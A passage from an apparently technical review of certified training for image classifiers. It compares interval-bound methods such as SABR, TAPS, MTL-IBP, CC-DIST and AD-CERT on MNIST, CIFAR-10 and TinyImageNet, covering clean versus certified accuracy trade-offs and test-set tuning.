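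IBP-R also attacks a larger box than the one it has to certify, with a radius of 4.2/255 for a target of 2/255.

### Small boxes around an attack point

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, keeps the interval loss but applies it to a smaller box. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute it as follows:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set the small radius to τ = λε.
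2. Run PGD in the full box to find a point x* with high loss.
3. Move x* inwards until each of its values is within ε − τ of the original image. Call the result x′.
4. Carry intervals of radius τ around x′ through the network and compute the certified loss from them.

The third step keeps the small box inside the full one. At λ = 1 the method is plain interval training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

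The two-input network from the first section has margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5. At the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, its true minimum margin is 0.7 and its interval bound is −0.1. With λ = 0.25, the small radius is 0.1. If the attack finds (0.6, 0), step 3 moves it to (0.7, 0). In the small box around that point, both pre-activations lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.5. The loss is then 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the true worst case and 0.74 for the full box.

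In this example, the attack found the worst point and the small box contains it. If an attack ends in the wrong part of the larger box, the small box can miss the worst point, and the loss may be too low.

When the input intervals shrink by the factor λ, the output intervals shrink by more. A ReLU layer multiplies the average width of very narrow intervals by the share of active neurons, but that of very wide intervals by about half. In certified networks, fewer than half of the neurons are active, so narrow intervals grow more slowly per layer than wide ones. Müller and colleagues prove that the output width of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with its input width if more intervals have negative centres than positive ones.

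They also counted ReLU states in three CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255. The first column of the table is for unperturbed images, and the second is for intervals over the full box.

| Training | Active ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses almost as many of its neurons as the PGD network, but has far fewer unstable ones. Its training objective also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than that of interval training. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the robust and clean losses was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for interval training.

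### Intervals for the first layers, attacks for the rest

TAPS, by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, splits the network in two. Intervals through the first part give a box of hidden states. In that box, PGD then looks for the lowest margin that the second part can produce, with a separate search for each wrong class. The loss is

L_TAPS = log(1 + e^(−p₁) + e^(−p₂) + …),

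where pᵢ is the lowest margin the search found for class i. The box is too large, which makes the loss too high, and the search may miss the worst point in it, which makes the loss too low. The two errors partly cancel. Separate searches matter because a single point chosen to maximise the total loss can still be classified correctly when other points in the box are not.

COLT also attacks hidden states, but it trains the network in stages. TAPS trains both parts together, which requires a gradient that runs back through the attack. The attack returns a hidden state ẑ, and the first part can only change the limits l and u of the box. Strictly, a small change in l moves a coordinate of ẑ only if that coordinate lies exactly at l. Most coordinates would then pass back no gradient, and a tiny shift could switch the gradient on or off. Mao and colleagues replace this rule with a gradual one,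 which they call a gradient connector:

∂ẑ/∂l = max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l) / (c(u − l))),  with c = 0.5.

For limits of 0.2 and 1.8, the value is 1 at ẑ = 0.2, 0.5 at ẑ = 0.6, and 0 at or above the midpoint, ẑ = 1. The rule for u is symmetric, so its value is 1 at ẑ = 1.8, 0.5 at ẑ = 1.4, and 0 at or below the midpoint.

The full training loss is the product L_TAPS · L_cert. By the product rule, its gradient is

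L_cert·∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS·∇L_cert.

If the interval loss is 6 and the TAPS loss is 0.4, the TAPS gradient gets 15 times the weight of the interval gradient. When the two losses are equal, their gradients get equal weight. For images that are hard to certify, training therefore gives most of the weight to the attack-based term.

STAPS, a variant of TAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one. On a small three-layer network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about one sixth of the interval loss's, and TAPS's was one fifth of SABR's.

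TAPS needs much more computation than SABR because of the separate attacks. Melis and colleagues give formulas for the computation per batch in units of one ordinary training step. With eight attack steps, SABR needs 10 units. TAPS on ten classes needs 46 if each part of the network accounts for half of the computation, and it needs more as the number of classes grows.

### Losses with one adjustable weight

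De Palma and colleagues suspected that the details of these constructions mattered less than a property that SABR already had. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets these conditions for α between 0 and 1:

- L₀ = L_adv and L₁ = L_cert.
- L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_cert.
- L_α is continuous and never falls as α rises.

Changing a single number then moves training from using only attacks to using only interval bounds. To test the idea, they built three expressive losses that are about as simple as possible. Let mᵢ be the margins at the attack point and qᵢ their interval bounds over the full box.

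- CC-IBP mixes the margins. It puts (1 − α)mᵢ + αqᵢ into the cross-entropy.
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: (1 − α)L_adv + αL_cert.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) · L_cert^α.

At the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the other two. CC-IBP resembles the mixture of bounds in CROWN-IBP, but it uses the attack margin in place of the linear relaxation and keeps α fixed throughout training.

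Suppose an image has an attack loss of 0.4 and an interval loss of 6. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives

0.99 · 0.4 + 0.01 · 6 = 0.396 + 0.06 = 0.456,

and with α = 0.5 it gives 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. If the true worst-case loss were 0.5, the first value would be a slight underestimate and the second a large overestimate.

The size of a term does not determine its share of the gradient. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin has size 1 − e^(−L), which is 0.33 at a loss of 0.4 and almost 1 at a loss of 6. At α = 0.01, the attack term therefore pulls on its margin with a strength of 0.99 · 0.33 ≈ 0.33 and the interval term with 0.01, so the attack term dominates by about 33 to 1. At α = 0.5 the strengths are 0.16 and 0.50, and the interval term dominates by 3 to 1. The same calculation for the other two losses gives:

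| Loss | Value at α = 0.01 | Attack pull : interval pull | Value at α = 0.5 | Attack pull : interval pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.42 | 99 : 1 | 2.71 | 1 : 1 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.46 | 33 : 1 | 3.20 | 1 : 3 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.41 | 490 : 1 | 1.55 | 5 : 1 |

These ratios understate how much the intervals influence the weights. Interval widths multiply from layer to layer, so changing a weight usually moves the interval bound much more than it moves the margin at a single point. This is probably why a very small α can be enough to make a network certifiable.

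The weights that De Palma and colleagues chose mostly follow the order in the table, with the smallest α for MTL-IBP and the largest for Exp-IBP:

| Setting | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-10, the best weight on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP was 125 times larger at a perturbation radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so training has to do more to make the network easy to certify.

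With these weights, the three losses produced similar networks. At 8/255, certified accuracy ranged only from 35.04% to 35.44%. At 2/255, Exp-IBP's certified accuracy was 61.65%, about two points below CC-IBP's, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher. A single attack step was enough in most settings, which keeps the computation needed for training fairly low. When De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR on TinyImageNet, it performed nearly as well as the new losses and much better than its published result. This supports their view that an adjustable and well-tuned weight matters more than the exact formula.

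The choice between MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP does matter when the interval loss is enormous, as it can be in deep networks without the initialisation and gradual schedule described earlier. With an attack loss of 0.4, an interval loss of one million and α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is about 10,000 and the Exp-IBP loss is 0.46. Lowering α enough to make the MTL-IBP loss manageable leaves it almost equal to the attack loss once the intervals narrow. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in an 18-layer residual network trained on a short schedule for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Interval bounds certified almost 20% of images after training with Exp-IBP and practically none with MTL-IBP, although the researchers had tuned both.

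### Whether a closer approximation trains better networks

SABR and TAPS rest on the assumption that a loss closer to the true worst case gives a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They approximated the true worst-case loss, which is too hard to compute, with the bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds per margin. For each method, they trained networks with five different weights, picked the network with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss, and checked how closely its training loss matched the branch-and-bound loss.

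The best networks were often not the ones whose training loss was closest to the branch-and-bound loss. At 2/255 their training loss was above it, and at 8/255 below it. The result at 2/255 is more convincing because the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must also exceed the true value. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss might still be close to the true value. The comparison used only 100 images for each network.

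This makes sense if the interval term also shortens the proof. Training has to make the network robust and make the proof short enough to finish, but an exact worst-case loss would reward only robustness.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two recent methods use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained because such networks are more accurate than certifiable ones. Both networks usually have the same seven-layer architecture, and the teacher stays fixed while the student trains.

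CC-DIST, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the two networks' features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. The student should keep its features close to the teacher's features for the clean image, whatever the perturbation. For each feature, let t be the teacher's value, h the student's value at the attack point, and h⁻ and h⁺ the student's interval limits. CC-DIST first pulls the limits towards the attack point,

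a = (1 − α)h + αh⁻,  b = (1 − α)h + αh⁺,

and then adds to the CC-IBP loss

β · sum over features of max{ (a − t)², (b − t)² }.

The larger square is the greatest squared distance from t to any point between a and b. For example, if h = 1, the limits are 0 and 3, and t = 1.2, then α = 0.5 gives a = 0.5 and b = 2, and the feature adds 0.64 before multiplying by β. With α = 0.01 it adds 0.04, almost the same as the squared distance at the attack point alone. The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features, or about 0.01 for the 512 features of the standard network.

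Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the extra term raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy hardly changed. Similar terms added to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised clean accuracy at 2/255 by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

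The student does not get its certifiability from the teacher. At 2/255, the verifier proved a teacher robust on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and its student on 64.4%. The teacher still has to be robust against attacks, because teachers trained only on clean images gave worse students.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Its loss is

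(1 − α) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv) ) + α · L_cert.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) here compares the student's class probabilities at the attack point with the teacher's on the clean image. The attack targets the student. Only the attack term differs from MTL-IBP, and the interval term still uses the true label.

The gradient of the new term with respect to the student's score for class i is (1 − α) times

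P_student(x_adv)ᵢ − P_teacher(x)ᵢ.

Ordinary adversarial training has the same gradient, except that 1 replaces the teacher's probability for the correct class and 0 replaces it for the others. A network can approach these values only by increasing its margins without limit. With a teacher, the best margin is finite. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a wrong class 0.1, the student's best margin between them is log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and certification easier.

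AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss because its teacher-based term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It still has a single weight that shifts training from attacks to interval bounds.

An ablation at 8/255 suggests that the teacher's robustness accounts for only part of the benefit. AD-CERT certified 35.85% of images with a robust teacher and 35.37% with a clean one, while CC-IBP certified 34.80% without a teacher. Softer labels may therefore help even when they come from a network that is easy to attack. However, these figures come from single runs and span only about one percentage point.

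### AD-CERT and CC-DIST under one teacher

Melis and colleagues also trained networks with the two distillation methods, using the same teacher, code and settings, and checked them with the same verifier. The column "withstood attack" gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Setting | Method | Clean | Withstood attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
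| | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy in every setting, by 5.4 points at 2/255, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy. The comparison does not show that matching probabilities is generally better than matching features, because all the settings were chosen for AD-CERT. In its original publication, CC-DIST certified about 64.4% of images at 2/255, and its clean accuracy was even higher than here. It therefore lost more than four points of certified accuracy in the new setup, which is most of the 5.4-point gap. According to Melis and colleagues, the main weights match those of the original, so the teacher is the main remaining difference. The verifier and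 its time limit also changed.

The table also does not show which network is more robust at 2/255. True robust accuracy lies between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT and between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-DIST, so either could be more robust. The main difference is that the verifier left more proofs unfinished for the CC-DIST network.

Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-DIST may regularise the network too strongly, because it also uses interval bounds in the distillation term. Their own results at 2/255 don't fit this explanation. Too much regularisation should lower clean accuracy and make proofs easier, but the CC-DIST network had higher clean accuracy and harder proofs. Using the same weight, α = 0.01, for both CC-DIST and AD-CERT may contribute to this. CC-DIST builds on CC-IBP, while AD-CERT has the same form as MTL-IBP. In the two-class example above, this weight gave the interval term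 about a third as much relative influence in CC-IBP as in MTL-IBP.

The evidence at 8/255 is more consistent. With four different teachers, AD-CERT certified between 35.21% and 35.84% of images and CC-DIST between 33.75% and 34.81%. Over three runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and CC-DIST 34.68%, with little variation.

### How the interval weight changes certified accuracy

Lowering the interval weight makes a network more accurate but harder to verify. Certified accuracy therefore rises at first, because the network classifies more images correctly and robustly, and collapses once the verifier can no longer finish. Results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of which Melis and colleagues take from CTBENCH, show the pattern:

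| Training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| PGD only | 88.67% | about 0% |

The best interval weight λ depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and checked each one with interval bounds, linear relaxation, and branch and bound. At λ = 1, all three verifiers certified almost the same images. As λ fell, the share certified by interval bounds dropped quickly, even though training used them. The share certified by linear relaxation fell more slowly, but the networks' higher accuracy never raised it. Only branch and bound certified more images at first, before its share fell too. A group that can use a stronger verifier or a longer time limit should therefore train with a smaller λ.

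AD-CERT behaves the same way. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply. In CC-DIST, raising the distillation weight β had a similar effect at 2/255.

The useful range of α can be narrow. For Exp-IBP at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found good compromises only very close to α = 0.1. Finding such a value is slow if each candidate needs a full verification run, so Melis and colleagues also tracked measures that are faster to compute during tuning, including the share of unstable ReLUs and the share of images that interval bounds certify.

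This sensitivity also makes published comparisons unreliable, because one network per method shows only one point on that method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods with equal effort across the whole trade-off, recent progress looked much smaller than the original publications had suggested, especially at large radii. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

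## How much clean accuracy a certificate costs

Most certified-training research uses the same seven-layer convolutional network. Mao and colleagues report in CTBENCH that after ordinary training it classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The version with the highest certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 classifies about 79% of the unperturbed images correctly, and the version with the highest at 8/255 classifies about 54%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 47.96% to about 40%, and on MNIST it falls by less than one percentage point.

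The table lists recent results for this architecture. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Source | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | – | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
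| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | – | 98.75 / 93.55 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
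| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | – | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* | – | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

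For each method, the rows from Kaulen and colleagues show the published network with the highest certified accuracy. The CC-DIST figures are averages over six runs. Some AD-CERT figures differ slightly from those in the previous section, which came from a separate comparison with CC-DIST.

At 8/255, all the certified accuracies lie within one percentage point of each other, so the order of the methods means little. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point for an accuracy near 35%, and when Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times, its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. SortNet, a specialised network without ReLUs, is clearly ahead at this radius with 40.39%. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the differences are real, and the best recent methods lead IBP by about nine points.

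### The cost of robustness and the cost of proof

Training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and making that robustness provable lowers it further. Comparing AD-CERT's certified students with their adversarially trained teachers roughly separates the two losses, because the students and teachers have the same architecture.

| Setting | Ordinary training, clean | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
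|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and certified training lowers it by another 9.5. On TinyImageNet, the drops are 1.2 and 6.7 points. At these small radii, most of the loss comes from making robustness provable.

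At 8/255, robustness and proof reduce clean accuracy by similar amounts, 17.7 and 19.9 points, but the split depends on the teacher. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers and kept the one whose student had the highest certified accuracy. That teacher was also the least accurate of the four on clean images. The most accurate teacher classified 78.95% of clean images correctly and its student 53.49%, a loss of 12.3 points for robustness and 25.5 for proof. The CC-DIST teacher and student at this radius, with 78.16% and 55.13%, are also further apart than the pair in the table.

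The students lose much less accuracy under AutoAttack than on clean images. The loss is 4.0 points at 2/255, 5.3 at 8/255 and 2.0 on TinyImageNet, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 the student does slightly better than its teacher. Much of the drop in clean accuracy therefore corresponds to images that the teacher classified correctly but not robustly. At 8/255, such images make up 31.6% of the total for the teacher and 17.0% for the student. That difference of 14.6 points accounts for most of the 19.9-point drop in clean accuracy, although these are net changes and individual images may have moved in other ways. The certificate therefore sacrifices fairly little accuracy if every input is attacked, but much more if most inputs are unaltered.

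*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports less extreme results on TinyImageNet. Its verifier proved the adversarially trained teacher robust on 17.4% of the first 500 images and the student on 32.6%. Clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 47.18% to 43.78%. On ImageNet64, a version of the much larger ImageNet dataset with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the gap in clean accuracy is wide again. At 1/255, the teacher classified 40.30% of clean images correctly and the student 28.17%. Under AutoAttack, their accuracies were 25.34% and 17.87%.

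### Certified training as a defence against attacks

At large radii, certified networks sometimes withstand attacks better than networks trained on PGD examples. In CTBENCH, TAPS reached 94.66% accuracy under attack on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.83% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SABR reached 36.11%, compared with 35.93% for PGD training.

The CIFAR-10 result probably has more to do with the PGD network, which had trained for 240 epochs, than with SABR. When Melis and colleagues used a 30-epoch schedule with a different optimiser, PGD training reached 42.55% under AutoAttack. EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training, also beat the certified networks, with 95.02% on MNIST and 42.48% on CIFAR-10.

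In their 2024 study of empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues tuned certified training for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. They combined it with single-step attacks, which make adversarial training much cheaper than PGD does. The simplest of these, FGSM, moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

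Training on FGSM examples can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still withstands FGSM but its accuracy under PGD abruptly drops to almost zero. In an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at radius 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding the interval term of MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented it at both radii. A likely reason is that FGSM's single step finds a harmful point only if the loss is nearly linear across the box, and narrow intervals limit how far the loss can depart from linearity.

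De Palma and colleagues also proposed a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, which ignores the ReLUs and carries the width of the box through the absolute weights:

d₁ = 2ε|W₁|·1,  d_k = |W_k|·d_(k−1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. The loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the entries of d in the last layer. ForwAbs needs one extra pass through the network, where interval bounds need two, and it prevented the failure as well.

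When these methods used a stronger single-step attack that starts from added noise, the trained networks withstood AutoAttack at 24/255 better than a network trained with five-step PGD, and they took less time to train. On shallower networks with longer schedules, plain interval training beat ten-step PGD training at large radii. But the interval weight has to suit the purpose, because accuracy under attack could fall a long way when De Palma and colleagues chose the weight to make the interval bounds tight.

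### Equal conditions for old and new methods

Papers on certified training often copy older methods' results from earlier work, which used different schedules, verifiers and time limits. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retrained six methods in one code base, with the same architecture, initialisation and kind of schedule, and checked all the networks with the same verifier. They tuned each method by grid search and raised the ℓ1 penalty until accuracy was about the same on training and validation images.

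They also corrected two errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. When a batch did not fit into memory, the code processed it in parts and normalised each part with its own mean and standard deviation. These statistics could also change between the attack and the loss computation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained.

The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP with that of the best of four newer methods (SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP), first as originally published and then after retraining.

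| Setting | IBP, published | Best newer, published | Lead | IBP, retrained | Best newer, retrained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.39% | 0.44 | 98.26% | 98.52% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
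| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

At the two large radii, 0.3 and 8/255, the lead over IBP was already small and shrank by about 70%. At 2/255 it shrank by a fifth, and on TinyImageNet it hardly changed. Some of IBP's gain comes from the stronger verifier, since the published IBP figures relied on interval bounds. After retraining, MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and TAPS had the highest on MNIST.

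Several of the gains in certified accuracy came with a loss of clean accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy over the originally published result but lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy and lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy.

### Searching for the whole front

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. The Pareto front contains the networks that no other network dominates. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the front of each method separately:

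1. Train ten networks with random settings.
2. Fit two statistical models, called Gaussian processes, that predict the clean and the certified accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest gain in hypervolume, and add the result to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 networks.
5. Run the whole search with three random seeds and merge the fronts.

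The hypervolume is the area containing every pair of clean and certified accuracies that at least one network found so far matches or exceeds. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers an area of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Adding a network with 75% and 64% extends the area by 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03, but adding one with 75% and 58% extends it by nothing. The search therefore rewards networks that offer a new trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, as well as networks that improve on an existing one.

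Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials per benchmark and restricted the search to useful networks, which at 2/255 meant at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. A complete verifier would have been far too slow for so many networks, so they used fast incomplete verifiers during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting fronts.

This shortcut worked well at 8/255, where both kinds of verifier ranked the networks almost identically. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, however, the rank correlation across ten networks was only 0.33, so the search there may have missed networks that only branch and bound can certify.

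The next table gives the two ends of each published front, again with clean accuracy before certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 to 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 to 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 to 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 to 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 to 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 to 30.82 / 22.20 |
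| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 to 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 to 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 to 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 to 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 to 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 to 39.75 / 30.67 |

On TinyImageNet, SABR leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, each by about two points. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads by only 0.12 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because retraining with other random seeds produced standard deviations of up to that size. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front, and the networks with the highest clean accuracy come from the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP.

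The tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy also changes along each front. At 2/255, SABR's most accurate network has 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy. Another SABR network, with 81.96% and 64.11%, loses 1.1 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.1 points of certified accuracy. Going on to the end of the front loses another 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. For IBP at 8/255, the loss in clean accuracy exceeds the gain in certified accuracy throughout. Giving up the first 5.3 points of clean accuracy adds 4.5 points of certified accuracy, and giving up the next 5.9 adds 2.5.

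A long search is not always necessary. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues also tried varying only the interval weight α, over 20 values, and kept the other settings from the original publication. Under a fast verifier, the full search matched the resulting trade-off between clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 and improved on parts of it at 2/255. But varying only α requires good values for the other settings, and finding those also takes tuning.

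### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues, like Mao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, chose these settings using the test images, which inflates the results. If 300 settings were equally good and their measured accuracies differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest measured accuracy would be almost 0.9 points too high on average. Real settings are not equally good, so the actual effect may be smaller.

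To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images and using the test images only at the end. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test images dominated the new ones for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. Some of this difference may come from training on fewer images, unless the final networks were retrained on the full training set. Still, the published accuracies, including those in the tables above, are probably higher than the networks would reach on new images.

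### Competing claims from 2026

The CC-DIST, AD-CERT and Pareto-front studies, all from 2026, each claim the state of the art for ReLU networks, but nobody has compared all three under the same conditions. Kaulen and colleagues did not include the two distillation methods, CC-DIST and AD-CERT, in their Pareto fronts. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST and with the CTBENCH figures, but not with those fronts.

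This matters most on TinyImageNet, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.19% is the highest in its own comparison, but the search found an MTL-IBP network with 30.67% and almost the same clean accuracy. That difference is larger than the one between AD-CERT and MTL-IBP in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than that of the closest MTL-IBP network at both radii, by at most half a point.

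Tuning may explain much of this. Melis and colleagues say they tuned very little because complete verification takes so long, whereas MTL-IBP's tuning used 300 trials. A search of the same size might also improve AD-CERT and CC-DIST. The verifiers also differed, as did the time limits, which were 600 seconds per image for CC-DIST and 1,000 for the other two.

### Choosing a network from a front

Suppose someone needs a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 80% clean accuracy and, subject to that, wants as many certified images as possible at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues list these networks near the limit:

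| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| SABR, first | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| SABR, second | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| SABR, third | 83.10% | 60.03% |

The network with 79.87% does not meet the limit. The other MTL-IBP network can be ruled out because the second SABR network has higher clean and certified accuracy. Of the remaining three, the first SABR network has the highest certified accuracy, but it clears the limit by only 15 images in 10,000, while sampling error is about 40 images. The second is the safer choice because it clears the limit by almost two points, and its certified accuracy is a third of a point lower. The third network's certified accuracy is another four points lower.

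CC-DIST would also qualify, but its averages of 81.59% and 64.43% are too close to those of the second SABR network to rank one above the other. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at this radius, but its clean accuracy of 79.21% is below the required minimum. It would come first if the minimum were 79%.

At 8/255, a strict minimum for clean accuracy leads to a different method. Among the published networks, only IBP (62.20% clean, 28.33% certified) and CROWN-IBP (61.43% clean, 28.72% certified) reach 60% clean accuracy. If the minimum is 55%, CC-DIST has the highest certified accuracy, with an average of 35.05%, just ahead of an MTL-IBP network with 34.72%.

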